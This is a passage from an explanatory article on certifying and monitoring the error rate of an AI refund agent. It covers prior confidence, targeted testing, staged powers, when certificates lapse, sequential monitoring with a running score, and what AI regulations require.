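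Suppose the shop wants a 95% probability that the severe-error rate is below 0.1%, and its only prior belief is that the rate is probably at most 0.01%. The least favourable prior puts that belief at exactly 0.01% and all remaining doubt just above 0.1%. The number of error-free tests then depends on how strong the belief is:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.01% | Error-free tests needed |
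|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without a prior, the shop needed 2,995. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence can reduce the testing of self-driving cars to a feasible level. The table supports this, but with a strong prior, most of the confidence comes from the prior rather than the test, and in the last row all of it does. The shop would therefore have to justify the prior to its insurer as carefully as the test.

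Prior confidence can come from a good record with an earlier version. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods that apply this evidence to an updated vehicle by assuming that the update is an improvement. This assumption is risky for language models, because Milletarì and Kundu found that extra training can make a model worse at some tasks.

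Testing only the requests where severe errors can occur saves far more tests. If the payment software never pays out more than the amount requested, the agent can wrongly refund more than $500 only when a customer asks for that much. Suppose these large requests are 0.5% of the total. The random sample of 400 then contained about two of them, and its upper bound of 0.75% is worse than the 0.5% bound that the shop knew without testing. If the shop instead tests 149 large requests and finds no severe error, it can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of large requests lead to one. Severe errors then make up less than 0.005 × 2% = 0.01% of all decisions. A random sample would need about 30,000 error-free tests to establish the same limit.

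*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies this principle to ordinary programs. Certifying a limit of one failure in a billion runs by sampling alone takes about three billion error-free runs. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule out failures for most inputs, so that only the rest need testing. If the remaining inputs together occur less than once in a billion runs, they need no testing either.

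People can often prove such things about the simpler software around a large language model, though nobody can yet prove them about the model's judgement. If that software sends every refund over $500 to staff, the agent can't make the severe error on its own, however bad its judgement. This is usually the least expensive way to keep a rare disaster below a limit. It takes some staff time, and the guarantee depends on the payment software and the staff. Littlewood and Strigini caution that a proof can contain mistakes, and that it applies to a description of the software rather than to the real product.

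The shop can also widen the agent's powers in stages, from refunds of $50 to $200 and then $500, so that early mistakes stay small while the shop gathers evidence. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* cautions that decisions under review show how often the agent fails with a reviewer present, whereas the shop needs to know how often it fails without one. A rule that restarts the count after each failure and approves the agent after 299 clean decisions in a row is also unreliable, because any agent that sometimes succeeds will eventually pass. An agent with a 1% error rate would need about 1,900 decisions on average.

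Even if the error rate per decision is below the limit, an error can become likely over a long series of decisions. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, 1,000 unattended actions have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure, according to the same paper.

### When a certificate stops being valid

A certificate covers one configuration, so any change to the model, instructions or tools invalidates it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* similarly requires the tested software to be the same version that the claim covers. The shop should ask its provider for a fixed model version, because some providers update a model without changing its name. Even a repair invalidates the certificate, because, as Littlewood and Strigini note, a faulty fix can make a program worse by any amount, and only a long run without failures can show that it hasn't. If the shop adds the instruction to count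 from the delivery date, it has good reason to expect fewer errors, but the certificate no longer applies.

A change of users can have the same effect. If the share of requests for more than $500 doubles to 1% before Christmas, the limit from the 149 tests rises from 0.01% to 0.02%. The shop can recalculate the limit this way as long as large requests are no harder than before. If a new group of fraudsters starts sending better forgeries, recalculating is not enough and the shop needs new tests.

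A certificate can also be invalid from the start if someone chose the tests or the pass mark after seeing results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that such a rule needs its own calculation of how often it passes a bad system. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of the agent's instructions, tests each on 299 new requests and releases one that makes no errors. If all ten have an error rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 40%, compared with 5% for a single version. To keep the total at 5%, the shop can allow each version a 0.5% chance of passing by luck, which requires 528 error-free tests per version.

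### Monitoring after release

After the release, staff can check a random sample of live decisions each week to see whether the error rate is still acceptable. But repeated checks produce too many false alarms, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%.

Statisticians have developed bounds that remain valid however often someone looks at the data. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* uses one and reports that it requires only slightly more runs than a bound for a single look. A simple version for the shop keeps a running score to detect whether the error rate has risen above 6%, and in particular whether it has doubled to 12%:

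1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each checked decision that was wrong, multiply the score by 0.12/0.06 = 2.
3. After each one that was correct, multiply it by 0.88/0.94 = 0.936.
4. Raise an alarm if the score reaches 20.

If the error rate is 6%, the expected score after any decision equals the score before it, because 0.06 × 2 + 0.94 × 0.936 = 1. If the rate is lower, the expected score falls with each decision. In both cases, a theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that the score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if staff check the score after every decision for years. If the error rate doubles to 12%, as it does for the refund agent after the holidays, the alarm comes after about 130 checked decisions on average.

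After a long good period, this score can be slow to react because it may have fallen far below 1 and has to climb back. The shop can restart the score every month and sound the alarm when it reaches 240 instead of 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm over twelve months below 5%. The alarm then takes about 230 checked decisions to sound, so staff have to check at least that many each month.

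Monitoring works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If the severe-error rate rose from 0.01% to 0.02%, the shop would have to check tens of thousands of decisions to have good evidence of the change. It is better to check every refund over $500 and a sample of the rest.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to perform consistently throughout their lifetime and to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which it does not quantify. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. High-risk uses include hiring and law enforcement, but an ordinary refund agent probably wouldn't qualify. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties for high-risk systems now apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

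Levy and Perl find no numerical limit in the other main frameworks either, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, but does not limit how often they may be wrong.

This is a real gap, but a single limit for all AI systems would not fill it, because an error rate means little without a specified population of cases and a scoring rule. Levy and Perl more practically suggest that authorities set a limit for each use. Until authorities do so, a provider can formally comply by stating an accuracy measured on easy cases.

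Other industries set numerical limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But a regulator can set a limit without anyone having measured the failure rate. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, strongly recommends statistical testing of software at its highest safety level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability this way. Aviation software certification has relied mainly on prescribed development practices. Littlewood and Strigini criticised these as an insufficient substitute for proof. Levy and Perl reply that they find no commercial air crash attributed to a failure of software certified under these rules.

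The shop and its insurer therefore have to agree on a limit themselves, and they can start from what the errors would cost. At 10,000 requests a month, a limit of 0.01% allows an average of one wrongful refund a month of more than $500.
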